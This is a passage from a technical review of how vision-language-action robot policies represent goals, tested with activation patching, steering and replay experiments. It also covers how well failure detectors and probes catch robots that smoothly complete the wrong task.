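Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another. Srivastava and Aqlan applied it to OpenVLA in four steps:

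1. Run the network on one camera image with instruction c, such as "put the bowl on the plate".
2. Run it on the same image with instruction d, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and save the activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but at one layer, replace the activations of some tokens with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the second run.

They score the result as

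ρ = (LD − LD_c) / (LD_d − LD_c)

where LD measures how strongly the network favours the first action code it would choose under d over the one it would choose under c. LD_c and LD_d are the values in the two unpatched runs. A ρ of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a ρ of 1 means that it had the same effect as changing the whole instruction.

If a patch changes the behaviour, the network must have been using the copied information. But that information could stand for a word, an object, a place or a ready-made movement, and it takes further tests to find out which.

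### Where OpenVLA's choice of task is located

Srivastava and Aqlan ran their patching experiment on 159 camera frames. At layer 8, the first action depended almost entirely on the instruction words that differed between the two tasks (ρ = 0.94) and hardly at all on the last prompt token (0.04). At layer 12, the instruction words still accounted for about two thirds of the effect. From layer 16 onward, they accounted for little of it (0.18), and the last prompt token accounted for most of it (0.77). So somewhere between layers 12 and 16, information about which task to do moves from the instruction words to the token that produces the first action code.

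One might expect that editing this token after layer 16 would switch the robot to another task. The researchers tried this and several other edits while the robot was running:

| Edit | Layer | Rollouts redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector at the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Add fixed vectors at the last prompt token and the action tokens | 12 to 20 | 0 of 122 |
| Copy activations once, before the first action code | 16 | 0 of 36 |
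| Copy activations at every action code | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Copy activations at every action code | 24 | 15 of 18 |

Two kinds of edit failed in every rollout, 158 in total. When the researchers copied activations only once, at the last prompt token, the first number of the movement shifted 95% of the way to the other task, but the other five numbers they compared shifted by at most 4%. The robot therefore received one number from the new task and the rest from the old one. A single edit to the last prompt token can't control the whole movement because OpenVLA uses the original instruction words again when it generates each later number.

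Of the two most successful edits, the vector at layer 8 is the better evidence of a goal. It was computed from other episodes and kept fixed, so the same pattern of activations worked in rollouts it didn't come from. The other edit, patching every action code at layer 24, requires running the network on the same image under the other instruction and copying the results across, which comes close to giving the robot that instruction.

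Even so, the vector acts on the instruction tokens only a quarter of the way through the network, where it may represent the words rather than the outcome. Changing the words would also redirect the robot, but that would not show that the network represents an outcome. The evidence also comes from only one model in one simulated scene. Most of the edits cover three pairs of tasks, and even zero successes in 18 rollouts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%.

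### Replaying a recorded movement

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines whether a policy's activations represent a task or just a path through space. Much of its evidence comes from π0.5, which has two parts. A VLM processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller 18-layer network called the action expert uses the VLM's internal states to generate 50 movements at a time.

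The researchers recorded the action expert's activations while the robot successfully carried out one task. They then put the robot in a different scene with a different instruction and, at every step, replaced the activations in the expert's last two layers with the recorded ones. They reasoned that the robot should look for the cup in the new scene if the activations represented a task such as "pick up the cup", but repeat its old movements if the activations represented a path.

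To decide which task the robot was following, they compared the direction of each movement a with the movements from ordinary runs of the recorded task A and the instructed task B:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

A positive Δ means the movement is closer to task A. By this measure, π0.5 followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it completed the instructed task in 2.6%. Random activations of the same size gave results at about chance, so the effect depended on the recording's content.

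Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they told the robot to put a soft toy in a bowl but gave it the recorded activations for stacking blocks, it went for the blocks in all 26 rollouts. With the tasks swapped, it carried out the recorded task in 18 of 26 rollouts. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without the recorded activations, the robot never switched tasks.

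Grant and colleagues next moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 rollouts, the gripper closed and released at the recorded position, whether or not anything was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Grant and colleagues call what they injected a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to positions in the workspace instead of to objects.

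These results are weaker evidence about the policy's ordinary behaviour than the percentages suggest. The researchers overwrote the expert's final layer at every position that produces a movement, so the new scene could not affect the output. They report that when they also reused the random noise from which π0.5 generates its movements, as they did on the real arm, the output matched the recorded movement exactly. Replaying the recorded motor commands would also send the arm to the old position. Without the injection, the same policy went to the moved object.

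Weaker injections are more informative because they preserve some information about the current scene. The researchers blended the recorded activations with the live ones in 35 simulated episodes at each strength. At 25% strength, the robot followed the recorded task in 4 episodes and still completed the instructed one in 19. At 50%, it followed the recorded task in 34. The recording therefore begins to dominate between 25% and 50% strength, but blending two finished movements can't show how the network selected either one.

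The similarity measure is also quite coarse. In one set of tests, the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, and 87% of episodes still counted as following the recorded task. A stricter comparison of the whole path favoured the recorded task in 87% of episodes overall, but in only 46% of episodes with long tasks.

### Differences between models

The result also varies greatly by model and scoring method. The main score excludes ties, where a movement is about equally close to both tasks.

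| Model | Follows recorded task, ties excluded | Ties included | Completes instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the column with ties also uses a different measure, based on the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded movement. That change probably explains most of GR00T's drop, since ties made up only 5.6% of its steps. Only π0.5 scores high however one counts. In the other models, injection reliably stopped the robot from doing the instructed task but less reliably made it do the recorded one. The comparison did not include the original OpenVLA.

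SmolVLA also has a separate VLM and action expert. Injecting the recording into the expert made the robot follow the recorded task in 78.6% of cases, compared with 25.6% for the VLM. In the failures, the arm reached for the wrong place when the expert was overwritten and tended to stall when the VLM was overwritten.

### Supplying a goal without an instruction

A different experiment by Grant and colleagues gives better evidence of something like a goal. In LIBERO-Goal, where the images alone don't reveal the task, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and edited the VLM's activations at the instruction tokens.

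With the filler alone, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction. Adding a single direction at layer 2 raised the number of completed episodes from 12 to 113. With a random direction of the same size, π0.5 completed the task in 6 episodes, and with a direction computed for another task, it did so in 2. Since only the VLM's activations changed, the action expert still had to compute the movement from the current images.

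Similar edits worked on GR00T, X-VLA and SmolVLA, although each model needed a different form. On OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert, the edit had almost no effect (8 of 30 episodes, compared with 6 for the filler alone). On π0.5, a pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed, but later edits at layers 2 and 5 worked. OpenVLA's fixed vectors also worked only in an early layer.

This edit had no competing instruction to override, whereas Srivastava and Aqlan's vector at layer 8 did. Grant and colleagues also computed their edits from runs of the same tasks in the same scene, so the edits restored a task the policy already knew how to do rather than constructing a new goal such as "cream cheese on the stove". Li's blend of two tasks' text states in π0 is the closest result to constructing a new goal.

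The experiment also weakens the case for a rule that Grant and colleagues propose for diagnosing failures from behaviour. They suspect the action expert if the robot goes confidently to the wrong place, and the VLM if it makes no committed movement. The rule fits the faults they injected into SmolVLA. But editing the VLM can also make a robot complete a chosen task competently. If an unedited VLM selected the wrong task, the robot would presumably go confidently to the wrong place, and the rule would wrongly point to the action expert.

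### Information about the goal that doesn't control it

Grant and colleagues also looked for a goal inside π0.5's action expert. They identified the 20 of its 1,024 activation dimensions at layer 17 that best distinguished four tasks. A classifier using these differences identified the task with 71.9% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They then copied only those 20 dimensions from one task into a run of another.

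The robot kept doing the instructed task, with 100% success on three of the five task pairs and 67% on a fourth. It should have switched tasks if these dimensions controlled the choice. Copying all 1,024 dimensions reduced success to zero on four of the five pairs. The researchers conclude that the expert represents the goal's identity separately from the movement's execution, but they acknowledge that the test doesn't show control over which goal the robot chooses.

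Even the separation is uncertain, because the robot again carried on as instructed after 15 dimensions associated with the direction of movement were also copied. If those dimensions were essential to the movement, replacing them should have disrupted it. Perhaps changing 2% of the activations has too little effect to matter, whatever the dimensions encode.

The test shows how probes can mislead someone diagnosing a failure. An engineer could read "bowl on the stove" from these 20 dimensions, overwrite them with another task's values, and still see the robot carry the bowl to the stove.

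### How much does the instruction matter?

A policy can represent the instructed goal only if using the instruction helps it fit the training data. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) explains why the instruction helps very little in many datasets. People usually record demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene, so a closed cabinet always appears with "open the cabinet", and the network can learn the right movement from the image alone.

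They express this as a limit on the information that instructions ℓ and actions a can share once the network has seen the image v:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene has only one instruction, this uncertainty is zero, and so is the limit. The instruction then can't improve the network's predictions on the training data, so training doesn't reward the network for using it.

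To measure the effect, Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images with the instructions hidden and compared it with one trained normally.

| Benchmark | Images only | Images and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 kitchen tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Hiding the instruction made little difference except in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene. The robot scored 9.8% there, about what it would score if it always did the same one of the ten tasks.

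The experiment shows that the instruction was mostly unnecessary, not that an ordinary policy ignores it. When Grant and colleagues removed the instruction from trained policies on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of episodes and π0.5 in 31.6%, while SmolVLA failed all 500. A policy can come to depend on an instruction it could have done without. It may also need some familiar text to move at all, without using the meaning of that text to choose a target.

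LIBERO-Goal forces a policy to use the instruction, but only to choose among ten equally likely tasks, which requires log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. A network could score perfectly by treating each instruction as a label for one of ten demonstrated movements. It wouldn't need to represent the object and the destination separately, and it would have no label for a new combination such as "put the cream cheese on the stove". OpenVLA had trained on far more varied data before fine-tuning on this scene, so it may have learned more than labels, but the ten tasks didn't require it to keep whatever else it had learned.

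Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined which parts of an instruction affect the movement. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and used patching to measure the effect in the action-generating layers of π0.5 and a newer GR00T model, N1.7.

Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had surprisingly little effect. For GR00T, the effect was about as large as that of replacing a noun with a synonym. An empty instruction affected both models much more, and reversing directions, such as changing "the left plate" to "the right plate", affected them most. Words that specify a place may therefore influence these models more than words that name an object, which would fit Li's finding that policies associate object names with locations.

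These findings call for caution, partly because Wulff and Cangelosi used the LIBERO-Long demonstrations, where Lian and colleagues' policy scored 86.0% without any instruction. Many of the object names were probably redundant there, and "cream cheese" might matter more in LIBERO-Goal. Wulff and Cangelosi also relied largely on a faster approximation of patching, which agreed closely with exact patching for GR00T (a correlation of 0.946) but not for π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs. Both methods measured how well the predicted movement matched a recorded demonstration, and no robot carried out the altered instructions.

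LangForce also introduces a training method of the same name to make policies use the instruction more. The method trains one branch of the network on images alone and another on images and instructions. It rewards internal action representations that let the network recover the instruction better than it could from the image alone. On a real arm, this raised success at picking up four kinds of vegetables from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. With blocks of an unfamiliar colour, success rose from 2 to 9 of 30 trials. The instruction influenced the robot more, but the robot still failed most trials when the instruction described something new.

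### Does a stated goal govern the action?

Some policies produce an explicit goal before they move. Zhong and colleagues list several forms this intermediate output can take, including a written plan, a picture or short video of the intended result, and an internal state trained for the purpose. An engineer could use any of these to locate a mistake, just as they could use π0.5's written subtask.

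An intermediate output can be diagnosed as the policy's goal only if it determines what the robot does. One test is to replace the stated goal while keeping the images and the instruction the same. If the robot follows the new goal, the stated goal governs its actions, but if it continues with the original task, the stated goal is closer to a description that doesn't control them.

In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) ran a test like this on a policy they had trained to form an "intent", the immediate objective of the next second or two of movement. A VLM watched each segment of a demonstration and interpreted what it achieved. The researchers then trained the policy's action-generating network to reproduce the VLM's internal representation halfway through its own layers, using the current images and instruction. The remaining layers generate the movement from this reproduced representation,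 the intent state.

The training was also designed to make the policy depend on the intent state. In half of the training updates, the later layers could get information about the images and instruction only through the intent state. In those updates, the network was penalised if another example's intent state worked nearly as well as the right one.

Intent training raised the success rate of a GR00T model on four simulated tasks from 61.5% to 85.5%. The researchers then replaced the parts of the intent state that distinguish one task from another, along with the matching parts of two related predictions, about the visual result and the purpose of the movement.

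| What the researchers inserted | Success at the instructed task |
|---|---|
| State from the same task | 84.5% |
| State from another task | 45.2% |
| State from an early stage of the task, throughout | 7.3% |
| State from a late stage of the task, throughout | 5.5% |
| Random noise | 1.0% |

The intent state clearly affects the robot's behaviour. With an early-stage state, the arm approached objects without grasping them, and with a late-stage state, it tried to put things down with an empty gripper. These are recognisable parts of the task done at the wrong time, which is better evidence that the state has meaningful content than a drop in success alone.

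However, when the intent state was replaced with one from another task, the robot still completed the instructed task nearly half the time. If the intent state fully determined the goal, that figure should have been close to zero. The action-generating layers can probably use the instruction as well as the intent state, because the finished policy reopens the direct route from the instruction that training sometimes blocked.

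The scores also don't show whether the robot pursued the inserted goal when it failed at the instructed one. The four tasks use different objects, such as a carrot and a plate or an eggplant and a basket, so the inserted goal would often have been impossible. A scene like the one in LIBERO-Goal, where every task can be done, would make a better test.

An engineer might misdiagnose a failure if the intent state contains the correct goal but inputs that bypass it produce the wrong movement. In π0.5, the prompt affects the actions only through the written subtask, but the images can also affect them directly.

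### Which kind of goal do these experiments find?

The experiments with hidden and altered instructions concern the instructed goal. They show whether the user's words affect the policy's actions, which depends mostly on whether the training scenes had more than one possible task. In LIBERO-Goal, the words do affect OpenVLA's actions.

The replay experiments provide only indirect evidence about the executed goal. The recorded activations determined the arm's path, and the outcome depended on which objects were along it. With the two blocks swapped, the same activations produced a different stack. If the activations had represented an outcome, the arm would have had to take a different path after the swap to build the same stack.

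The early edits are the best evidence that an ordinary VLA represents a goal. They show that an internal state selects a task and causes the robot to carry it out. To count as a goal, the state must also represent an outcome, and so far it could equally well represent a familiar instruction. Lee and colleagues trained their intent state to represent what the movement achieves, so it comes closer to representing an outcome, but it only partly controls the action. The 20 dimensions in π0.5's action expert don't qualify as a represented goal, because replacing them didn't change what the robot did.

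Combining the early edits with the moved objects could test the missing half. A researcher could add OpenVLA's layer-8 vector for "bowl on the stove" while the robot has a different instruction and the bowl is somewhere new. At layer 8, unlike in the replay experiments, the current image can still affect the movement. The vector would represent something about the bowl itself if the arm went to the bowl, but would be selecting a memorised reach if the arm went to the bowl's old position. Neither Srivastava and Aqlan nor Grant and colleagues report such a test.

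OpenVLA's design limits where the error behind the cream-cheese failure could have occurred. Each token draws only on the tokens before it, and "put the cream cheese on the stove" begins with the same four words as the familiar "put the cream cheese in the bowl". Given the same image, the activations at "cream cheese" must be identical under both instructions. If the network processed the object's name incorrectly only in the new instruction, the error must have arisen after those words, when the network combined them with "on the stove" or gathered the whole instruction into the last prompt token.

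A probe at the last prompt token could show whether "bowl on the stove" was already the leading candidate before the arm moved, as it often was in the similar π0.5 failures described in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. Patching the activations at "on the stove" could then show whether those words had caused the switch. Srivastava and Aqlan made their edits on tasks that OpenVLA had trained on, and the five rollouts in which OpenVLA substituted a familiar task for a new one remain unexplained.

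## Do failure detectors notice a robot that completes the wrong task?

An engineer who doesn't know why OpenVLA moved the bowl could still stop the robot in time if an alarm went off. Several detectors run alongside a policy and estimate whether the current rollout will fail. Most are fast because they reuse numbers the policy already computed. But the failures in their published examples are mostly dropped objects, missed grasps and frozen arms, which look quite different from a robot smoothly completing the wrong task.

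### Detectors that read the policy

*SAFE* (2025) is the main example. At each step, a small network takes the activations from the policy's last layer and outputs a single failure score. SAFE trains this network on policy rollouts from several tasks, each labelled a success or a failure. Training pushes the score up throughout failed rollouts and down throughout successful ones. SAFE can't identify why a rollout failed because the labels don't include causes.

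The score normally changes as a rollout goes on, so the alarm threshold changes too:

δ_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the mean score of successful rollouts at step t, and h_t is a margin that depends on the false-alarm rate the engineer will accept. At a rate of 10%, at most 10% of new successful rollouts should ever cross the threshold, provided they resemble the ones used to set it.

On ten long LIBERO tasks, SAFE detected OpenVLA's failures with an AUROC of 0.73, both on the tasks used to train SAFE and on new ones. For π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action codes, the AUROC was 0.90 on the training tasks and 0.80 on the new ones. Detectors based on OpenVLA's uncertainty about its action codes scored close to chance. SAFE works across tasks because activations from failing rollouts tend to fall in the same region regardless of the task. In one example, OpenVLA missed its grasp but went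 on to the placing movement, and SAFE flagged the failure.

Among the 2026 successors, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find where in a rollout the failure begins. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds training rollouts with altered scenes and reworded instructions. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed rollouts because it flags unusual activations and inconsistent movements.

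A wrong-goal completion would count as a failure under SAFE's labels, so a detector of this kind could learn to recognise one from examples. But ordinary rollouts may not contain any, and OpenVLA's failures on the familiar LIBERO-Goal instructions were all stalls. A detector trained on those rollouts would learn to tell stalls from completed tasks. If the robot put the bowl on the stove when told to do something else, the detector might count that as a success. VLA-FAIL may also miss these failures, since a policy can carry out a familiar movement steadily even when the instruction asked for a different one.

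### How often policies complete the wrong task

How much this matters depends on how often policies complete the wrong task. Fang and colleagues measured this with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's scenes but asks for a different task that is also possible there. For example, the instruction may name an object that was only part of the background during training. Each policy attempted each of the 50 tasks 50 times. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the right object and whether the robot completed the task, then did the same for the task the policy had learned in that scene.

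| Policy | Touches instructed object | Completes instructed task | Touches object from training task | Completes training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

On average, all four policies completed the training task far more often than the instructed one. Fang and colleagues call this a counterfactual failure. But when the instruction named a background object in one set of scenes, π0 completed the instructed task more often, in 34.4% of rollouts compared with 19.1% for the training task.

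Lack of skill explains only part of the problem. In the same set of scenes, the researchers removed the object used in the training task and repeated the instructions. Average success for the first three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could often do the instructed task, but the familiar object distracted them from it.

These rates probably don't apply to the cream-cheese scene, because that scene isn't tied to a single learned task and OpenVLA usually didn't perform a familiar task there instead of a new one.

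Fang and colleagues also tried to correct the failures. They computed the movement twice, once with the instruction and once from the images alone, and exaggerated the difference:

a = a_images + ω · (a_instruction − a_images)

An ω of 1 gives the ordinary policy, and the π0.5 experiments used 1.5. With a separate network trained on images alone, π0.5 completed the training task in 36.2% of rollouts instead of 60.9%, but its success at the instructed task rose only from 13.2% to 21.7%. The share of rollouts that completed neither task rose from about 26% to 42%. Many of the wrong-goal completions evidently became other kinds of failure, which may be easier for a detector to notice.

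The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. Each scene had three possible tasks. In the scenes below, they trained the policy on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of the other two, then gave each instruction ten times. The table lists successes out of attempts for the instructions with one demonstration.

| Instruction | Went for the instructed target | Went for another target |
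|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Sprite | 6 of 10 | None |
| Pick up the Fanta | 6 of 9 | Coke, 1 of 1 |
| Pick up the mustard | 3 of 6 | Tape, 3 of 3; Pringles, 0 of 1 |
| Pick up the Pringles | 2 of 8 | Mustard, 1 of 2 |
| Pick up the cup on the left | 1 of 2 | Middle cup, 8 of 8 |
| Pick up the cup on the right | 3 of 3 | Middle cup, 7 of 7 |
| Pick up the corn can on the plate | 6 of 8 | Can in the bowl, 2 of 2 |
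| Pick up the corn can in the bowl | 4 of 5 | Can on the plate, 4 of 5 |

The robot went for the wrong target in 29 of 80 trials and picked it up in 26 of them (90%). It went for the right target in the other 51 trials and picked it up in 31 (61%). The comparison mixes different objects, and the cups account for over half of the wrong targets. Still, a detector that judged only how well the grasp was going would have rated the wrong-target trials as going better overall.

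The wrong target wasn't always the one with the most demonstrations. In the corn-can scene, the policy was trained on 20 demonstrations with a can on the table, but its errors were between the plate and the bowl. A detector therefore can't rely only on checking for the scene's most familiar task.

In another scene, the researchers trained the robot mainly to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they told it to put an apple on the tray, it added both fruits in 8 of 10 trials. A detector that checked only for an apple on the tray would have reported those trials as successes.

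### Forbidden tasks

Srivastava and Aqlan tested monitors directly on rollouts in which OpenVLA competently did something it had been told not to do. The clearest case is the forbidden tasks, which OpenVLA carried out in 95 of 120 rollouts. It stalled in the other 25, and none of the five phrasings reliably stopped it:

| Phrasing | Carried out the forbidden task |
|---|---|
| "not" | 27 of 30 |
| "do not" | 27 of 30 |
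| "don't" | 12 of 20 |
| "never" | 13 of 20 |
| "you must not" | 16 of 20 |

From matched starting positions, the robot completed a task in 81 of 92 trials when told to do it and in 76 of 92 when told not to. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The network encoded the negation, since a linear classifier reading layer 4 could perfectly distinguish instructions containing "not" from ones with a neutral word in its place. At layer 28, balanced accuracy was still 0.76. But the probe that predicts which task OpenVLA will complete gave similar results for plain, polite and negated instructions, with the probability of the named task staying at 0.73 or higher through layer 28 in all three cases. None of the ten instructions in OpenVLA's fine-tuning data contains a negation, so the model had little opportunity to learn how "not" should change its movements.

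Srivastava and Aqlan compared three kinds of monitor on these rollouts. One measured action entropy, or how widely OpenVLA spread its probability over possible action codes. Another was a success probe on the last layer, similar in spirit to SAFE but simpler. The third used the goal probe to compare what the robot seemed to be doing with what the instruction allowed:

s = (highest log p(k) among tasks k that are not allowed) − (highest log p(k) among those that are)

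Here p(k) is the probe's probability that the robot will complete task k, and "none of the ten" counts as one of the possible outcomes. A positive s means the most likely outcome is one the instruction rules out. The alarm goes off if s stays above a threshold for ten steps in a row. The researchers set the threshold so that roughly one in ten ordinary rollouts in which the robot follows the instruction would trigger the alarm.

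Action entropy, which measures the uncertainty in OpenVLA's action predictions, flagged 21% of the forbidden completions and 19% of the stalls, so it barely distinguished the two.

The researchers reversed the success probe's alarm so that it went off when the probe predicted that the forbidden task would succeed, but it flagged only 7% of the forbidden completions. The low figure may be partly due to the alarm threshold, which was set using ordinary rollouts.

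The goal probe flagged all 95 forbidden completions, but it also flagged all 25 stalls, because it detected the task named in the instruction regardless of the "not". One line of code that searches the instruction for a negation could produce the same result.

Some of those 25 alarms may have been less mistaken than the scoring suggests. The researchers count a stall as compliance because the robot didn't do the forbidden task. But OpenVLA stalled about as often in these rollouts (21%) as in rollouts with ordinary instructions (22%), so many of the 25 alarms were probably raised by failed attempts at the forbidden task. Someone worried about what the robot was trying to do might want to know about those attempts.

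### Instructions that change partway through

Changing the instruction during a rollout is a more informative test, because the robot may or may not obey, and a detector can't tell which from a keyword. Srivastava and Aqlan used six pairs of tasks that involve the same object. In each of 285 rollouts, they started the robot on one task and switched the instruction to the other after a set delay. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 99 rollouts, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23. Six of those 23 ended within ten steps of the switch, too soon to score, which left 17 wrong-task rollouts.

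Whether the robot followed the change depended heavily on the pair of tasks. It followed the change in all 24 rollouts for one switch and in none of 24 for another. A rule that used only the pair and the time of the change, without watching the robot, had an AUROC of 0.96. To remove this advantage, the researchers also compared rollouts that shared the same switch. The table gives those scores, the scores for the 17 wrong-goal completions alone, and the share of all 180 ignored changes that set off each alarm.

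| Monitor | AUROC within the same switch | AUROC for wrong-goal completions | Ignored changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal probe on OpenVLA's layer 32 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 88% |
| Outside probe on images and text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 85% |
| Probe on object and gripper positions | 0.79 | 0.98 | 81% |
| Success probe | 0.74 | 0.75 | 46% |
| Goal probe on OpenVLA's layer 4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 49% |
| Action entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 39% |

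Predicting from the time of the change alone scores 0.76 within the same switch, because OpenVLA obeyed late changes less often. The success probe did no better. The layer-32 goal probe scored higher, but the confidence interval for its lead over timing alone runs from −0.01 to 0.26, so the lead is uncertain.

The second row matters most for anyone without access to a policy's activations. The outside probe used only general-purpose image features from DINOv2, a vision network, and a list of the words in the current instruction. The difference between it and the probe on layer 32 of OpenVLA was 0.02, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06, so reading the activations helped very little, if at all.

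A probe given only the positions of the gripper and four movable objects scored highest on the 17 wrong-goal completions. This makes sense, because position is a good clue once an arm is moving toward the wrong place. However, 17 rollouts are too few to rank probes with such close scores, and differences between the task pairs may have raised all of the scores in that column. Most of the evidence for every monitor comes from the 163 stalls.

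The outside probe only had to choose from a fixed list of ten tasks or none, in a single scene, and the simulator had labelled its training rollouts with the task that OpenVLA eventually completed. A general failure reasoner such as *AHA* usually gets a recording of an unfamiliar robot without such a list. I-FailSense, trained on labels that record only whether a video matches an instruction, doesn't need a list, but it can't name the task that the robot is doing instead.

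Both goal probes learned to predict the executed goal, which is the task the robot would complete, and the camera image often shows where the arm is heading. Their equal scores therefore mean that an outside observer could predict OpenVLA's behaviour about as well as someone reading its activations. They don't mean that the outside probe identified the state causing the behaviour. Srivastava and Aqlan needed their edits to the network to identify that state, and such edits can't be made through an outside probe.

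The monitor would also need adapting for the cream cheese, since the instructed outcome isn't among the ten on the list. An engineer could make "none of the ten" the only allowed outcome. The alarm would then go off if the probe predicted "bowl on the stove". This might well catch the substitution, but the study doesn't report how its monitors scored on the 24 rollouts with new combinations.

### Carrying on with an empty gripper

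Some failures fall between a clumsy movement and a wrong task. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 situations in which a policy's own mistake left the scene in a bad state, and tested whether policies could still finish the task. In one rollout, the robot fails to grasp a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another, the robot is told to open the top drawer of a cabinet but makes a placing movement near the plate.

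When the robot misses the bowl and still moves its empty gripper to the plate, the failure is hard to classify. The missed grasp is an execution error, but the movement to the plate is accurate and matches the instruction. A robot pursuing the outcome "bowl on the plate" should go back for the bowl, so the behaviour looks more like a memorised sequence. But the policy may also have been pursuing the right outcome and failed to detect that the gripper was empty.

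SAFE caught a similar case, so a policy-based detector may be able to detect an empty gripper. The drawer example is closer to completing the wrong task and may be harder to detect. The benchmark gives these rollouts as individual examples and doesn't report how common they are.

In another example, the robot has mistakenly picked up the bowl instead of the cream cheese. When the recovery test begins, the gripper is open but the bowl is still next to the cream cheese. The policy reaches for the cream cheese again and keeps hitting the bowl because it doesn't move it out of the way first. Unlike in OpenVLA's substitution, the arm goes for the right object, so picking up the bowl doesn't always mean that a policy is carrying out a task involving the bowl.

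Liu and colleagues grade the situations by how much the robot has to repair. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT recovered in 56.9% of cases when it only had to retry the action, 30.8% when it had to adapt the action to a changed scene, 8.9% when it first had to restore the object's position, and 3.9% when something else in the scene was in the way. An alarm raised after the robot has moved the wrong object may therefore come too late for the policy to recover on its own.

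### Separate corrections for the goal and the movement

If a detector can tell a wrong goal from a bad movement, the robot can respond differently to each. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this distinction. A VLM, usually Claude Opus 5.5, checks the robot every few seconds of movement. It receives the user's request, recent camera frames, and a table comparing the movements the policy commanded with those the arm made.

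When the robot is doing the wrong task, the VLM writes a new instruction. The robot then opens its gripper, reverses the movements it has made, and starts again. When the task is right but the arm keeps drifting off course, the VLM sends a correction, such as "push right, slightly", to the part of the policy that generates movements. The researchers had to train the policy to use this feedback. When they added it to the instruction of a policy without this training, success under a random drift fell from 42% to 16%.

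One experiment shows why the two corrections aren't interchangeable. The researchers reworded requests to a policy called Fast-WAM, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "The stove needs to be on now", and tested it with and without a constant error added to every movement.

| Help from the VLM | Success without drift | Success with constant drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 1% |
| Movement feedback | 57% | 56% |
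| Movement feedback and rewritten instruction | 73% | 81% |

Movement feedback fixed most of the damage from the drift but did little about the misunderstood requests, which rewriting the instruction helped with. When both kinds of help were used, the success rate was higher with drift than without it, but this may be due to chance because each figure comes from about 90 rollouts.

Once the robot had started moving, it usually had to reverse its movements to complete a new task. When the user changed the task after the third batch of movements, Fast-WAM completed the new task in 7% of rollouts if it only received the new instruction, and in 91% if it also reversed its movements. Reversing earlier also helped. In another test, the robot was given the instruction for a different task, and only the VLM was given the task the user wanted. The robot completed the requested task in 96% of rollouts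 if it backed up as soon as the VLM corrected the instruction, but in only 56% if it waited until the VLM flagged it as off task.

In these tests, though, the mistake was mostly in the instruction. A robot that fetches the cream cheese because someone told it to is following its instructions, and the VLM can spot the problem by comparing two sentences. OpenVLA, by contrast, received the correct instruction and moved the bowl anyway. The tests with reworded requests are closer to OpenVLA's failure, because the policy received the right request and misunderstood it.

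One baseline result also shows that a success rate can hide a policy's failure to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues told Fast-WAM to fetch one grocery item when the user wanted another. Without help from the VLM, it still delivered the item the user wanted in 53% of rollouts. The policy had learned to fetch that item in that scene, so it probably wasn't following the incorrect instruction, just as the policies in LIBERO-CF didn't follow theirs.

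The cream-cheese failure would be harder for RoboThink to correct than to notice. Given the request, a VLM could probably detect the gripper closing on the bowl, and the robot could put the bowl back. But rewriting helps by turning an unusual request into a command the policy can already follow, and OpenVLA's fine-tuning data has no command for putting the cream cheese on the stove.
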